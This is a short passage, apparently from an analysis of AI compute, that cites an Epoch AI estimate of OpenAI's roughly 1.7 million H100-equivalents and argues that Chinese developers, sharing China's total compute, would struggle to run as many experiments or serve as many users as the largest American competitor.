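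The most demanding developers need far more than that to train models, run experiments and serve users. Based on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all of China at the end of 2025. Chinese developers must share China's total with each other and with every other user. A Chinese company could therefore train a large model on domestic chips but still be unable to run as many experiments, or serve as many people, as its largest American competitor.
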